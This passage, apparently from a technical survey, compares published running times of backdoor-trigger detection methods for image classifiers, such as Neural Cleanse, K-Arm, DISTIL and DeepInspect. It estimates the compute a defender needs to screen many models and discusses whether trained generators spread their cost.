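TrojAI limited entries in Rounds 2 to 4 to an average of ten minutes per model, which made such time savings necessary. K-Arm averaged between three and five minutes on the competition's server. The full version of DISTIL took about two hours in Round 4 on an RTX A5000, so it would almost certainly have exceeded the limit. The fast version took about four minutes.

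### Published running times

| Method | Model under test | Hardware | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Faces, 1,283 classes | Titan X | 5.2 hours, or 1.3 with early selection |
| Mask-free search | ImageNet, one pair of classes | GTX 1070 Ti | 5.4 seconds for the pair |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Quadro RTX 6000 | 3.7 minutes |
| UNICORN | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Server with six Quadro RTX 6000s | 2.7 times Neural Cleanse |
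| DeepInspect | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | RTX 2080 | 0.19 times Neural Cleanse |
| BTI-DBF | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Machine with four RTX A6000s and four RTX A5000s | 77 seconds |
| BTI-DBF | ImageNet subset, 200 classes | Same machine | 1.6 hours |
| DISTIL | TrojAI Round 11, up to about 130 classes | RTX A5000 | 14.4 hours, or 0.2 for the fast version |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the graphics cards differ in speed, and the models differ in size, image resolution and number of classes. Comparisons made on one machine are more reliable.

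Xu and colleagues, who developed the rival method BAN, measured BTI-DBF's times. On the same machine, they also timed FeatureRE, which searches the model's internal features for triggers, one class at a time. It took 298 seconds on CIFAR-10, about four times as long as BTI-DBF. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, a single class took more than two hours, so they estimate that a full scan would take over 400 hours, about 250 times as long as BTI-DBF.

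BTI-DBF saves so much time because it doesn't search class by class. But its running time still rose 75-fold between the two datasets, even without the preliminary training that one version of the method includes. Most of the increase probably comes from larger images and a larger set of clean data.

BAN took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on the ImageNet subset. It perturbs the model's weights and checks whether the resulting errors concentrate in one class. It saves time partly because it doesn't recover a trigger.

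### Does a generator spread its cost?

A trained generator can be reused to search for triggers across the classes of one model, but it may have to be retrained for each new model. Supporters of generators are therefore only partly right when they argue, as they often do, that training takes a lot of compute but that this compute is spread over many searches.

DeepInspect is the clearest example of sharing across classes, because one generator serves them all. Chen and colleagues compared its running time with that of Neural Cleanse on an RTX 2080:

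| Model | Classes | Faster method | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | Neural Cleanse | 1.7 times |
| Traffic signs | 43 | Neural Cleanse | 1.2 times |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | DeepInspect | 5.3 times |
| Faces | 2,622 | DeepInspect | 9.7 times |

Sharing one generator across classes starts to save time somewhere between 43 and 1,000 classes. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 improved DeepInspect's speed relative to Neural Cleanse by a factor of nine. The improvement would have been a factor of 100 if the generator's training time had stayed fixed while Neural Cleanse's running time grew in proportion to the number of classes. The models and images differ too, so this isn't a clean test, but a generator that has to learn triggers for 1,000 classes probably needs much more training than one that learns ten. For the three largest models, DeepInspect also needs an auto-encoder,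 a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, because training a generator for full-size images would be too unstable and take too much computation. The defender also trains the auto-encoder for the suspect model, and the published times include that training.

A direct search can save more time than a learned generator by skipping classes. On 1,000-class models, DeepInspect, which trains a generator, was about five times as fast as Neural Cleanse, while K-Arm, a direct search, was nearly 1,000 times as fast with pre-screening. The two experiments may have used different settings for Neural Cleanse, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Direct search can also avoid the loop over classes. The amount of computation in Harikumar and colleagues' search doesn't depend on the number of classes, according to a review by Gao and colleagues.

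The defender normally has to train a new generator for each suspect model, because DeepInspect, BTI-DBF and UNICORN all learn from one model's responses, and another model will have a different backdoor or none. Starting from the previous generator's weights might help if the models are similar, but none of these timings measures that.

Only a pretrained prior can be reused unchanged across classifiers. GLIDE needed training only once, and DISTIL can use it on any number of image classifiers, so $P$ is zero for the defender. But the defender still needs compute for every run, and each attempt takes 50 denoising steps.

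Suppose a defender wants to screen 1,000 classifiers with ten classes each. DeepInspect would need to train 1,000 generators. Fast DISTIL would need no training, but it would need 10,000 runs, which would take about 30 hours at 11 seconds each. The full version of DISTIL would need 90,000 runs and take more than 11 days. In both versions, doubling the number of classifiers would double the time.

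The defender could reduce the number of runs by using K-Arm's methods. UNICORN suggests using K-Arm's scheduler to speed up its own search. Pre-screening should also work with DISTIL, since it needs only the suspect model's scores on clean images, which DISTIL already requires for its final test. If pre-screening removed as many classes as it did on ImageNet, a 1,000-class model would need 20 runs of Fast DISTIL instead of 1,000, which would take about four minutes instead of three hours at the same speed per run.
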